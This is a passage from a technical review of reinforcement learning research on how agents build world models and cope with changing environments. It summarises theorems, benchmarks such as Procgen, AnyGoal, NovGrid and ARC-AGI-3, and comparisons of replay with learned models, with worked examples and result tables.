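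The proof derives the model from the agent's choices. Suppose driving fast earns the robot 1 on a dry floor and −1 on a wet one, while driving slowly earns 0. An observer knows these rewards but not p, the probability that mopping leaves the floor wet.

1. The observer tells the robot that someone has mopped the floor. Driving fast would earn 1 − 2p on average, which is negative, so the robot drives slowly.
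2. The observer tells it that someone has dried the floor, and the robot drives fast.
3. The observer announces a lottery: mopping with probability q, and otherwise drying. Driving fast now earns q(1 − 2p) + (1 − q) = 1 − 2pq on average.
4. The observer raises q until the robot switches from fast to slow. An optimal robot switches when 1 − 2pq is zero, so p = 1/(2q).

If the robot switches at q = 0.625, then p = 0.8. A similar lottery for unmopped floors gives 0.1, so mopping affects wetness. The full proof repeats this procedure, starting with the variables that affect the utility directly and working back to their causes. If the robot may lose up to 0.05 by choosing wrongly, it can switch anywhere between q = 0.594 and q = 0.656, so the observer knows only that p is between about 0.76 and 0.84.

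Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with a good causal model can find a low-regret policy for any known intervention. An agent that has to detect a shift itself has a harder task than one that is told about it, so it needs to know everything the informed agent needs to know. But to predict when the floor will next be wet, the robot also needs the cleaner's timetable in its model.

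Richens and Everitt assume an agent that is robust to shifts caused by interventions on every environmental variable, which is a demanding requirement. They expect agents robust to fewer shifts to reveal part of the causal model, but their theorems don't establish how much.

### New goals in a stable environment

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for agents that pursue many goals in one environment. The agent observes the full state and can get from any state to any other, and the environment's rules never change. A goal can require up to n subgoals, completed in order. The agent's probability of achieving each goal must be at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability.

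Under these assumptions, the policy determines every transition probability P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With P = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the limit is about 0.06 for goals with 101 subgoals and 0.03 for goals with 401.

The proof again relies on a switch between two options. An observer offers the agent two goals that both involve trying the same action 100 times. The first is to get a certain outcome at most r times, and the second is to get it more than r times. A capable agent chooses the likelier goal, and its first action shows which one it has chosen. As r rises, the agent switches from the second goal to the first near the median number of times the outcome would occur, so a switch at around 80 means that the outcome has a probability of about 0.8.

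Agents that optimise only for the next step are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can choose optimally even though its policy gives no information about the transition probabilities.

They also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered models were still accurate on average. The models' errors fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

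This theorem assumes a stationary environment, so it doesn't show what an agent needs when conditions change. Richens and colleagues compare it with the earlier theorem and conclude that coping with new conditions takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. For example, suppose mopping and wetness always change in the same time step. To plan, an agent only has to predict their joint values after each action. If an outside influence changes just one of them, the agent also needs to know which causes the other.

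### When the context is hidden

In both theorems, the agent knows the shift or goal it faces. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that know their goal but have to infer the conditions from experience. The paper also allows actions to affect the environment, an extension that Ceriscioli and Mohan made to the causal theorem in 2025.

Yamin and colleagues prove that when two contexts look identical at some point but require different actions there, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have different memory contents at that point. For example, suppose the agent always reaches the point, a wrong action there lowers its return by 1, and its return is within 0.1 of the best possible in each context. Ignoring discounting, the two distributions of memory contents can then overlap by at most 20%.

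A second theorem gives conditions under which the memory also contains a model of each action's immediate effects. The memory must be good enough to estimate the values of a set of test goals that each depend on the next state. Someone could then use the memory to reconstruct the local transition probabilities, in as much detail as the test goals can measure.

The researchers tested both ideas in ForkWorld, where a corridor leads to a fork and the goal is at the end of the upper or lower arm. In half of the conditions, the "up" and "down" controls are swapped. They also trained a separate decoder to predict the next position at the fork from each agent's internal state. The last column shows the error of always guessing the most common next position:

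| Agent | Success rate | Decoder's error | Error without internal state |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 19% | 28% | 28% |
| Remembers the last three steps | 88% | 33% | 47% |
| Recurrent memory of states | 75% | 17% | 46% |
| Recurrent memory of states and actions | 78% | 28% | 48% |
| No memory, but told the context | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Recurrent memory, and told the context | 78% | 0% | 52% |

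An agent without memory could have succeeded half the time by always choosing the same arm. It did worse because the two contexts gave it conflicting training signals, and it often hesitated at the fork until time ran out.

The corridor contained no clue to the context, so the agents had to test the controls to learn it. On the first visit to the fork, the researchers could identify the context only from the internal states of the two agents that had been told it. After an agent with memory had tried one arm and come back, they could identify the context from its internal state at least 97% of the time.

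### Having a model and using it

These theorems show that an observer can recover a model from a sufficiently capable agent's policy or memory, but not that the agent represents the model separately or uses it to plan. Richens and colleagues make this point about their own result, which holds for any agent architecture. A huge table listing a good action for every situation and goal would satisfy the theorem's conditions as well as a planner.

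Having a model does not guarantee success either. In ForkWorld, the decoder made no errors with the recurrent agent that was told the context, so the agent's internal state contained everything needed to predict its moves at the fork. The agent still failed in 22% of its attempts. DreamerV3-type agents have a similar problem when their world models retain old tasks but their actors lose the skills.

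Training for good performance does not ensure that an agent will learn a causal model. Richens and Everitt explain that rewards from many environments give the agent an incentive to learn one, but it can't if its data fit several different models. In that case, no training method can guarantee low regret under all the shifts in their theorem.

### Causes that never varied

Data fail to determine the model in this way whenever a relevant cause stays constant throughout training. Suppose every corridor in the robot's first building was heated. The robot learned that 80% of mopped floors are wet when it arrives, but that figure describes only heated corridors. One model might treat heating as irrelevant, while another might predict that unheated floors always stay wet. Both models fit the data equally well but make different predictions for the first unheated corridor the robot enters. Neither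 collecting more data in the heated building nor adding heating to the graph will show which model is right.

The robot can learn the effect only if the heating varies or it gets the information elsewhere. Its designers could vary the heating in a simulator, though the simulator would need the correct physics of drying. They could also build in knowledge such as measurements of how temperature affects evaporation.

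Even when the cause varies, its effect may be hard to isolate if a hidden variable changes with it. If the caretaker turns off the heating only on humid days, the records will mix the effects of temperature and humidity. The robot could separate them by turning the heating on and off at random. But an agent often can't control the causes that matter most to it, such as the weather.

### Learning a graph from a changing environment

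*Tackling Non-Stationarity in Reinforcement Learning via Causal-Origin Representation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents COREP, a method that tries to learn causal structure while an agent acts in a changing environment. COREP treats the environment as a changing mixture of stationary ones, each with its own causal graph, and aims to learn the union of these graphs, which contains every link that appears in at least one of them. WISDOM outperformed COREP on the robot-arm tasks.

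COREP converts the observed state into a set of nodes and estimates the strength of the link between each pair. Two networks then process this graph:

- **The core network** is meant to learn the stable structure. It updates only when the agent's recent errors in predicting future reward fall outside their usual range, 1.96 standard deviations either side of the average.
- **The general network** updates continuously to capture details that the core network misses.

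COREP combines the outputs of its two networks, compresses them into a latent variable and gives this to an ordinary policy trained with PPO. Extra penalties favour graphs with few strong links and keep the two networks' graphs similar.

Zhang and colleagues tested COREP on 12 simulated control tasks, in which they disturbed the next state f(s, a) as follows:

s′ = f(s, a) × (1 + α[c₁ cos(c₂t) + c₃ sin(c₄i)])

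Here t is the time step, i is the episode and α sets the strength of the disturbance. The simulation drew new random values for the coefficients c₁ to c₄ at every step.

Over five runs per task, COREP did better than PPO alone, the meta-learning method VariBAD, and FN-VAE, which models several hidden causes of change. These are the average scores and standard deviations on six of the tasks:

| Task | COREP | FN-VAE |
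|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole | 743 ± 21 | 710 ± 65 |
| Reaching, easy | 965 ± 17 | 913 ± 39 |
| Reaching, hard | 947 ± 23 | 928 ± 22 |
| Catching a ball in a cup | 878 ± 19 | 851 ± 32 |
| Running | 651 ± 44 | 607 ± 75 |
| Standing on one leg | 646 ± 26 | 581 ± 47 |

COREP's lead on these tasks ranged from 2% to 11%. It was larger on several harder tasks, such as swimming and four-legged walking. Performance fell considerably when the researchers used a single graph network or removed the rule that limits the core network's updates, so both parts of the design contributed.

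These results are better evidence that COREP handles disturbances than that it identifies their causes. The disturbance multiplies every part of the state by the same factor, so the tests do not show whether COREP can identify which of several mechanisms has changed. One of COREP's penalties also pushes the link from node A to node B to be as strong as the link from B to A. Zhang and colleagues justify this by how their type of graph represents hidden common causes, but the penalty makes it harder to learn which variable causes the other.

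The researchers displayed some of the graphs COREP learned and found that the core network concentrated on a few nodes, as they had intended. They did not compare the graphs with a known correct one. A simulator with a known causal graph would allow that comparison, and changing one mechanism at a time would show whether COREP updates the right part.

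## Testing generalisation beyond the training distribution

To find out whether an agent can cope with new conditions, researchers have to control what changes between training and testing. For years, most reinforcement learning researchers changed nothing and tested each agent on the game it had practised. The resulting score does not distinguish an agent that has learned how the game works from one that has memorised a sequence of moves.

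### How a test is built

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes tests of generalisation using a contextual Markov decision process (MDP). This is a collection of MDPs, one for each value of a context, such as the number of a game level, the friction of a floor or the identity of a patient. The context can affect the starting state, the transition probabilities, the rewards and the agent's observations, and it stays the same throughout an episode. The researcher chooses one set of contexts for training and another for testing, then scores the policy by its expected reward over the test contexts.

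Some kinds of variation are much easier to program than others. Of the 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues surveyed, 76% varied the starting state and 53% varied what the agent observes, but only 36% varied the rewards and 35% the dynamics. One environment varied only the dynamics, and none varied only the rewards. Much of the published work on generalisation therefore tests agents on new layouts and images, and is weak evidence of how they would cope with a change in dynamics, such as a failing motor.

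The difficulty of a test also depends on where its values lie. Suppose an agent trains with friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, and with gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. Kirk and colleagues use this example to separate three kinds of test:

| Test | Friction | Gravity | What the agent met in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | 0.5 | 1 | Both values together |
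| New combination | 0.5 | 0.5 | Each value, but never both at once |
| Extrapolation | 0.2 | 0.5 | No friction this low |

Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect a standard policy to behave correctly at context values it was not trained on. It needs a further assumption, such as that the environment's rules change smoothly with context. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) makes this assumption. Its method approximates the transition and reward functions as linear around a training context, then generates artificial experience for nearby contexts. Like any linear approximation, it can become less accurate farther from the training context.

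The researcher also decides how much the agent may adapt. A zero-shot test allows no further training on the test contexts, but the policy can have a memory, so a robot can still test the floor with its first few steps and adjust its gait within the episode. Other tests let training continue and measure how quickly the agent recovers.

Finally, the agent may or may not know the context. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes experiments by Benjamins and colleagues in which knowing the context did not always help. NS-Gym, a toolkit for decision processes that change over time, lets users choose whether the agent is told nothing about a change, told that something has changed, or also told the size of the change.

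### Procgen and the generalisation gap

An early standard test came from OpenAI. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Procgen, a set of 16 video games whose levels a program generates at random. An agent trains on 500 levels of a game, or 200 in the easy version, and then plays levels from the full range. The usual measure is the generalisation gap:

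gap = average score on training levels − average score on test levels

Agents overfitted strongly to small training sets and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many games, once the training set was large enough, adding levels also raised the training score. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the range of levels acts as a curriculum, so what an agent learns on some levels helps it on others.

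In another experiment, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on the same levels in the same order every episode. The agents became competent at the first several levels, but shuffling the order revealed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

Procgen's test levels come from the same generator as its training levels, so the gap between training and test scores measures memorisation more than generalisation beyond the training distribution. A single random number determines everything about a level, so a researcher cannot ask for the same layout with faster enemies or easily verify that a test level contains a new combination of features. Kirk and colleagues recommend environments that generate some features at random and let the researcher set others.

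The gap between training and test scores can also be misleading. An agent that acts at random has a gap of about zero. An agent that scores 40 in training and 38 in testing has a smaller gap than one that scores 90 and 70, but its test score is much lower. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend comparing test scores first. The gap is useful as additional information when a developer needs an agent to perform about as well after deployment as it did in training.

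### Changing one factor at a time

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *stable-worldmodel*, built a platform that gives researchers this control. It can change colours, shapes, sizes, lighting, masses and friction separately in many simulated environments. They demonstrated it on Push-T, a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. The table gives the success rates of three JEPA world models after changes to a single factor:

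| Change | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20.0% |
| Colour of the background | 6.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Colour of the agent | 12.0% | 8.0% | 18.0% |
| Size of the agent | 22.0% | 18.0% | 4.0% |
| Shape of the agent | 26.0% | 52.0% | 18.0% |
| Shape of the block | 12.0% | 14.0% | 8.0% |

Changing the background colour hurt the performance of LeWM and PLDM more than any other change tested, even though it has no effect on how the block moves. DINO-WM started at only 20%, so its two-point drop when the agent changed colour is weak evidence of robustness.

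Maes and colleagues also checked whether prediction error could replace these planning tests. They recorded 256 attempts in each of four settings, from the model's own training data to random behaviour with every factor changed. Errors grew as the settings became less familiar, but the errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped. A world model's prediction error is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent can use the model to reach a goal.

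### Familiar parts in new combinations

Some tests of generalisation introduce an unfamiliar element, such as a new colour. In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether world models can handle situations in which every part is familiar. They trained each model on expert recordings of one of four simulated tasks and then gave it a different goal in the same environment, with eight new goals in all. In Avoid-T, for example, a model trained on Push-T has to guide the agent around the block instead of towards it.

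The researchers checked that the positions, angles and actions in the new tasks were each familiar from training. Each value had to lie within its training range, and by two further measures at least 95% of the values had to be more typical than the rarest 1% in training. They also measured how rare the full combinations of these values were. Combinations matter because an expert at Push-T nearly always moves towards the block, so a model can fit the recordings by learning where the expert goes next while making little use of the action it receives as input.

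These are the planning success rates for two groups of tasks. The model in the last column received the true positions and angles instead of images.

| Task | LeWM | Sensorimotor World Model | Model given the true state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T (training task) | 84.7% | 84.7% | 92.7% |
| Avoid-T | 27.3% | 85.3% | 100% |
| Stack-T | 46.0% | 32.0% | 70.7% |
| Insert-Peg (training task) | 26.7% | 70.0% | 74.0% |
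| Avoid-Peg | 28.0% | 74.0% | 92.0% |
| Extract-Peg | 6.0% | 24.0% | 16.7% |

LeWM's success rate fell by two thirds on Avoid-T, although moving around a flat surface is easier than pushing a block. The Sensorimotor World Model has nearly the same architecture, but it is also trained to infer the action between two successive latent states, so it has to represent what actions do. It kept its success rate in all four free-movement tasks but lost much of it in all four tasks that require careful contact with an object.

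The model given the true state followed the same pattern, so poor vision cannot explain all the failures. A more likely explanation is that contact depends on more variables. When an agent moves through open space, its next position depends on its present position and its command, both of which are familiar. When it pushes a block, the outcome also depends on where and at what angle it touches the block. Nam and colleagues prove that new combinations do no harm if the model has correctly learned each mechanism and the inputs to each are familiar, but expert recordings alone may not meet those conditions.

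The researchers checked whether models ignored actions by keeping the situation fixed, replacing the expert's action with nine others and measuring how much the prediction changed. Predictions changed less where experts nearly always did the same thing. This fits the proposed explanation, although a small change is not necessarily an error.

AnyGoal also supports what Maes and colleagues found about prediction error. In Cube-Hop, a task with a robot arm and a block, the Sensorimotor World Model's short-range prediction error was 84 times its error on the training task, but its success rate rose slightly, from 72.7% to 75.3%. Many routes lead to the goal when nothing is in the way, so a planner can succeed even if the model predicts any one of them poorly.

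The rules of the environment stay the same throughout AnyGoal. In AutumnBench, a set of small interactive grid worlds, an agent first explores a world without rewards and then has to use what it has learned in an altered version of that world.

### Sudden novelties

In all of these tests, the change happens between training and testing. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, studies changes that arrive without warning while the agent is still learning. He classifies them by their effect on the best solution:

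- A barrier makes it longer, as when a door starts to need two keys instead of one.
- A shortcut makes it shorter, as when lava becomes safe to cross.
- A delta leaves its length the same, as when a door needs a blue key instead of a yellow one.

Balloch's test environment, NovGrid, adds such changes to simple grid worlds. It measures how far an agent's performance falls if the agent does not adapt, how well the agent performs after one episode of experience, how long it takes to recover, and its final performance.

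He used these tests, along with a simulated walking robot, to compare eleven agents. All of them used PPO, but they explored in different ways. NoisyNets adds random noise to the network's weights, RE3 rewards the agent for visiting a wide variety of states, and ICM rewards it for reaching outcomes of its own actions that it failed to predict. The average numbers of steps to recover were:

| Agent | Door needs another key | Lava becomes deadly | Robot's thighs become longer |
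|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 1.5 million | 2.6 million | 3.4 million |
| NoisyNets | 1.0 million | 1.0 million | 1.7 million |
| RE3 | 1.2 million | 0.9 million | 4.3 million |
| ICM | 1.6 million | 7.6 million | 4.2 million |

Balloch suggests that ICM adapts slowly because its curiosity covers only changes the agent causes, so it may miss a change from outside. Adaptation times also varied widely between runs, especially for barriers. With PPO alone, the standard deviation for deadly lava was 2.1 million steps.

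Recovery time can be a misleading measure when a change opens a shortcut. When lava became safe, six of the eleven agents had the same recovery time of about 20,500 steps, with no variation between runs, probably because their old route still worked and they had nothing to recover from. Some agents never found the new route. In a separate comparison, DreamerV2 adapted faster than PPO when the door needed another key, but it never discovered that the lava was safe. CLaP can similarly miss a shortcut while its old route works.

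### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, the set of games in which Opus 5 encountered a reversing control, tests how quickly an agent can learn rules it has not seen before. The games are turn-based and come without instructions, so the player also has to discover the goal. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about 500 members of the public tried the games before the launch. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who finished it, so the test measures how efficiently an agent learns as well as whether it succeeds.

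The benchmark appeared in March 2026, and the first results were very low. The blog post *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. ARC Prize's *Results* shows how fast this changed:

| Date (2026) | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
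| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

The strongest models have thus solved the benchmark, though many smaller ones have not. Inkling 2 Small, for example, was released in November and scored 2.55%. GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Models can therefore work out unfamiliar rules from very little experience, at least when the rules are deterministic and the goals are fixed, as in these games.

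Memory made a large difference to Astra's score. ARC Prize tested the model with two harnesses, the programs that pass information between the game and the model. One carried forward only the notes Astra wrote, and the best score was 62.7%. The other also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations, which raised the best score to 99.9%.

A third harness let Astra write and run code. In a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra built a planner, a model of the patrols and a program that compared its predictions with what it observed. It was correcting an explicit world model much as the robots described earlier did, but with readable rules instead of network parameters.

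### Scores for a sequence of tasks

Continual learning needs measures that cover several tasks. Researchers usually test the agent on every task after each stage of training. Suppose a robot learns to carry trays across a dry floor, then a damp one and then a wet one, with these invented scores out of 100:

| Tested | Dry floor | Damp floor | Wet floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 10 | 10 | 10 |
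| After training on the dry floor | 80 | 30 | 20 |
| After training on the damp floor | 90 | 80 | 40 |
| After training on the wet floor | 60 | 75 | 85 |

Four common measures come from this table:

- **Average performance** is the mean of the last row: (60 + 75 + 85)/3 ≈ 73.
- **Forgetting** is the best earlier score on a task minus the final one, averaged over all tasks but the last: [(90 − 60) + (80 − 75)]/2 = 17.5.
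- **Backward transfer** is the final score minus the score just after training on that task, averaged over the same tasks: [(60 − 80) + (75 − 80)]/2 = −12.5.
- **Forward transfer** is the score just before training on a task minus the score of an untrained robot, averaged over all tasks but the first: [(30 − 10) + (40 − 10)]/2 = 25.

Forgetting and backward transfer differ here because the robot's performance on the dry floor improved after practice on the damp floor, then fell below its level before that practice once the robot trained on the wet floor.

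None of these measures shows whether the robot anticipated a change. Forward transfer comes closest, because it scores the robot on a floor before it has trained there. But a robot that has learned to walk carefully on a damp floor will do better on a wet one even if it did not predict a wet floor.

Forward transfer can also fail to detect anticipation. In the earlier row of rooms, the reward is about to move from room 4 to room 5 after step 40. If a researcher measured forward transfer by placing the reward in room 5 and running the current policy with the time still at step 40, the anticipator would go to room 4, the right choice for that step, and score zero, just as a tracker would. It would go to room 5 only if the researcher also moved its clock forward to step 41.

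### What a test of anticipation needs

A test of anticipation has to score a policy on future conditions before the agent gets any feedback from them. The conditions must also follow a pattern that the agent could have learned. One possible procedure is:

1. Stop giving the agent new data at some point before the change.
2. Move its clock forward to a time after the change, along with any other cues it would have by then.
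3. Score what it does before it receives any feedback about the new conditions.
4. Repeat the test with agents that trained on the same conditions in shuffled order, and compare the scores.

The last step separates anticipation from general skill. If the tray-carrying robot scores 60 on the next floor when the floors follow a pattern and 55 when their order is random, only 5 points come from knowing the order. The pattern should also lead to some conditions that are new to the agent. If the pattern only repeats, an agent can do well by looking up what happened at the same point in the last cycle.

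Prospective risk meets the central requirement, but most of the benchmarks above do not. In Procgen, AnyGoal and stable-worldmodel, conditions do not develop over time, and Balloch's novelties come without warning. A contextual MDP, unlike LILAC's model, draws each episode's context independently, so there is no pattern to forecast. NS-Gym could be used to test anticipation, because researchers can schedule changes to its parameters.

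### How a test can mislead

Even a well-designed test can overstate how well an agent generalises if the agent has already met the test conditions. Robotics researchers often train in simulations with randomly varied physics, a method called domain randomisation, so that the real world will fall within the training range. If friction varied from 0.2 to 1 in training, success on a real floor with friction of 0.4 is useful but not evidence of extrapolation. Prior exposure is harder to check for in language models because their training data are so large. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark therefore keeps some of its 135 games private.

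Developers can also fit a method to a test without training on it, by choosing the settings that score best there. Suppose a developer tries 20 settings that all have a true success rate of 50%, with 50 attempts each. On average, the best one will score about 63% by luck, but about 50% on a fresh test. Balloch avoided this by choosing settings on other problems, using a task without any novelty for the grid worlds and a cart that balances a pole for the walking robot.

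A signal that would not exist in real use can make an agent look better at handling change than it is. In the two-room example with a fixed schedule, a tracker earns 70% of the reward. If the researcher tells it about each move just before it chooses a room, it can earn 100%, as much as the anticipator, because a move can only be to the other room. Such a signal is reasonable if the real system will have it too, as when an engineer tells a robot about a new gripper.

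Small differences in procedure can affect results as much as the change being tested. LeWM succeeded in 94% of attempts in the standard Push-T test run by Maes and colleagues, and in 84.7% when Nam and colleagues tested it. In the set-up for changing one factor at a time, it succeeded in only 50.8% before any factor was changed. A drop is therefore meaningful only against a baseline from the same set-up. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on that benchmark to 38.3% by using two API settings. François Chollet of ARC Prize accepted settings that are available to all users and not designed for the benchmark, provided that companies report them along with the cost.

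An average score can also make very different responses to a change look the same. For example, two agents might each complete 1,000 episodes, with a change halfway through. One fails every time for 50 episodes and then recovers completely. The other drops from 100% to 90% and stays there. Both succeed in 95% of episodes, but the first agent's failures would be dangerous if it were driving a car, and the second never adapts. Reporting the size of the drop, the recovery time and the final level shows the difference.

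An agent that never recovers has no recovery time, so Balloch's averages include only the runs in which an agent learned the task both before and after the change. A method that recovered quickly in two runs out of ten and failed in the other eight could therefore have the best average, so Balloch also reports how often each method recovered.

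## Prediction and memory compared, and combined

Predictive models and stored memories are both ways to prepare for new conditions, and they differ partly in degree. Like a model, a replay buffer can return a reward and a next state for any state and action it contains, by looking up what happened last time.

### Replay as a model

*When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides, 2019) treats a replay buffer as a non-parametric model, one that keeps the data instead of fitting a fixed set of parameters to them. It defines planning as extra computation that improves an agent's predictions or behaviour without new data, so an agent that trains repeatedly on stored steps counts as planning. In a small maze, a replay agent and an agent with a learned model improved at a similar rate when given more updates per real step.

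If a learned model reproduced every recorded step perfectly, and the agent used it only to repeat recorded actions from recorded states, the training would be identical to replay. A real model makes errors, so when used this way it should do no better than replay. It can help only if the agent uses it to predict outcomes that aren't in the replay buffer.

Van Hasselt and colleagues identify two such uses. The first is planning forward from the present state to choose an action. In a complex environment, the buffer rarely contains the present state, and even when it does, it records only the actions the agent took there. Model errors also do less harm here. If the model predicts a shortcut that doesn't exist, the agent tries it and collects data that correct the model.

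The second is planning backward, in which the model predicts which state and action probably came before a given state, and the agent updates the value of that earlier state. If the prediction is wrong, the updated state may not exist, whereas an error in forward planning changes the value of a real state. In a grid with four rooms, backward planning learned faster than forward planning. When moves were not random, however, it matched replay early in training and did slightly worse later.

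Taking single model steps from stored states can even make learning diverge. Suppose there are two states, every reward is zero, and the agent estimates the states' values as w and 2w, so the correct w is zero. The model predicts that state 2 always comes next, and the discount factor is 0.99. Updates in both states then move the value towards 0.99 × 2w = 1.98w, from w in state 1 and from 2w in state 2. The update in state 1 pushes w away from zero much more than the update in state 2 brings it back, so w keeps growing if the agent samples both states equally often. Replaying complete episodes avoids this, because if state 2 nearly always came next, nearly all the stored steps would start there. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that such replay is stable for linear value estimates.

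Van Hasselt and colleagues tested their argument on 26 Atari games against SimPLe, a model-based agent that had learned each game from 102,400 interactions, or about two hours of play. SimPLe's creators had compared it with Rainbow, a replay agent whose usual settings suit 50 million interactions. Van Hasselt and colleagues made Rainbow train after every interaction instead of every fourth, and start replaying much earlier. This version matched SimPLe after 70,000 interactions. By 100,000, its median score was about 25% higher, and it did better in 17 of the 26 games. The two agents used almost the same amount of data, and Rainbow used less computation, with 3.2 million replayed steps to SimPLe's 15.2 million simulated ones.

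That result is now mainly of historical interest because later agents use their models differently. SimPLe predicted screen images and trained its policy only on simulated play. MuZero searches forward from the present state, as van Hasselt and colleagues recommend. The Dreamer agents train on whole sequences of imagined steps, so they also learn about the states the model generates. These later agents all train their models on replayed experience, so they combine the two methods.

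### Memory search in place of a trained model

Malato and Hautamäki (2025), in *Zero-shot World Models via Search in Memory*, built a world model out of stored experience. They trained a network to encode images, but did not train a model of how the environment changes from one step to the next. Their method works in four steps:

1. Encode every recorded image as a latent vector.
2. Store each vector with the action taken and the vector that followed.
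3. To predict the next state, find stored vectors close to the present one in which the agent took the same action, and use what came next.
4. To predict further ahead, search again from the predicted vector.

They compared three versions with PlaNet, and in one experiment gave both kinds of model the same recordings of a racing game. They measured one-step error as the difference between the predicted and actual latent distributions. With 5 recordings, the error was 312 for the version that takes the best match from each recording and 339 for PlaNet. With 30 recordings, the errors were 86 and 169.

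In a 20-step example, PlaNet's predicted images became unreliable after about 10 steps, while two of the three memory versions stayed consistent. The third, which averages the nearest vectors regardless of which recording they come from, had low latent errors but often produced incoherent images.

The researchers also had each model plan 20 actions at a time on five tracks. On every track, at least one memory version scored higher than PlaNet, but none was reliable. The version that copies the single closest match scored 15.7 to PlaNet's 5.3 on one track and 0.3 to PlaNet's 3.1 on another. The memory versions chose actions that were common among the retrieved records, so they may have gained partly by imitating the recorded driving.

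The comparison did not match the methods' computation, since PlaNet needs training, while the memory versions search their store at every predicted step. PlaNet is also an early world model, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. Malato and Hautamäki found that the success of memory search depends on how well the recordings cover the environment, which limits it in large worlds such as Minecraft. The rules of the games also stayed the same throughout.

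### Planning when the goal moves

A learned model is more useful when the agent can correct one part of it and work out the consequences. *Planning with Expectation Models for Control* (Kudashkina, Wan and colleagues, 2021) tested this in a corridor of nine cells. One end gave a reward of 20 and the other gave nothing, and these rewards swapped ends every 500 episodes. Each step subtracted 1, and a move went in the wrong direction one time in ten.

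One experiment compared Q-learning with agents that planned using either the true model or a learned one. Each time the goal was swapped, Q-learning took a long time to find it again, while both planners' performance dipped briefly and recovered. One-step Q-learning updates only the cell the agent has just left, so information about the new goal spreads back along the corridor slowly, over repeated visits. A planner can update the other cells between real steps.

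All the agents had the same number of episodes, but the planners used more computation, and they recovered faster when the researchers allowed them more planning. No agent predicted the swaps, even though these came on a schedule, and none had a stored policy for each end, so the experiment compares two ways of tracking a change. Kudashkina and colleagues warn that old transitions in a replay buffer could slow learning in such an environment, but they did not include a replay agent.

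They also show how a planner can misuse a model that predicts only the average next state. Suppose an action leads to room 2 or room 3 with equal probability. Turning left carries no penalty in room 2 and a penalty of 5 in room 3, and the penalties for turning right are reversed. An agent that can see which room it is in can always avoid the penalty. A planner that averages the rooms before choosing a direction expects a penalty of 2.5 either way. In the corridor, a planner with this flaw recovered from the swaps faster than Q-learning but did worse overall. The researchers corrected the flaw by having the planner learn values for states instead of actions.

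### A remembered route or a map

*When Remembering and Planning Are Worth It* (Madani, Burns and colleagues, 2026) compares simple habits, remembered routes and planning in a changing grid. Each day, an agent leaves home and looks for food behind barriers, some of which have moved overnight. It sees only the neighbouring cells and estimates its position by counting its moves, which sometimes go wrong.

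The most elaborate agent stores up to five days of observations and learns how reliable they are at each age. If 10% of barriers move each day, for example, it learns that a barrier seen yesterday is still there about 90% of the time. It uses these probabilities to generate a possible map, plans a route and replans if it meets an unexpected barrier.

These are the average numbers of steps to food on a 15×15 grid, over 20 days in each of 50 environments. Barriers filled 30% of the grid, 10% of them moved each day, and 2% of the agent's moves went wrong:

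| Main strategy | Fallback | Steps to food |
|---|---|---|
| Move towards the smell of food | Random moves without turning back | 200 |
| Move towards the smell of food | Least-visited cells | 99 |
| Repeat yesterday's route | Least-visited cells | 209 |
| Build a map and plan | Least-visited cells | 80 |
| Shortest route, with full knowledge | None | 15.5 |

Madani and colleagues mainly compare the map planner with the first agent, but changing that agent's fallback removes most of the gap. The planner's advantage also comes mostly from difficult days, since the two agents' medians were close, at 35 and 37 steps. Comparing the planner with the agent that follows a remembered route is more informative, because both use the same fallback and neither can smell food. When nothing moved and the agent made no errors, the remembered route took 39 steps on average and the planner took 18. An old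 route can reach the food without being short, and a single new barrier can block it.

Planning helped more in larger grids with more barriers. Without motion errors, the planner needed as little as a thirtieth of the first agent's steps. As motion errors became more common, its advantage shrank and eventually reversed, especially in large grids. An agent that has lost track of its position records barriers in the wrong cells and then plans around them.

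The researchers also moved the food each day between two or four corners, either in a fixed order or at random. The table shows how the planner's average number of steps depended on the length of its memory:

| Days remembered | Two corners, fixed order | Two corners, random | Four corners, fixed order | Four corners, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 178 | 124 | 182 | 179 |
| 2 | 28 | 81 | 192 | 165 |
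| 5 | 35 | 59 | 33 | 159 |
| 10 | 30 | 55 | 41 | 129 |

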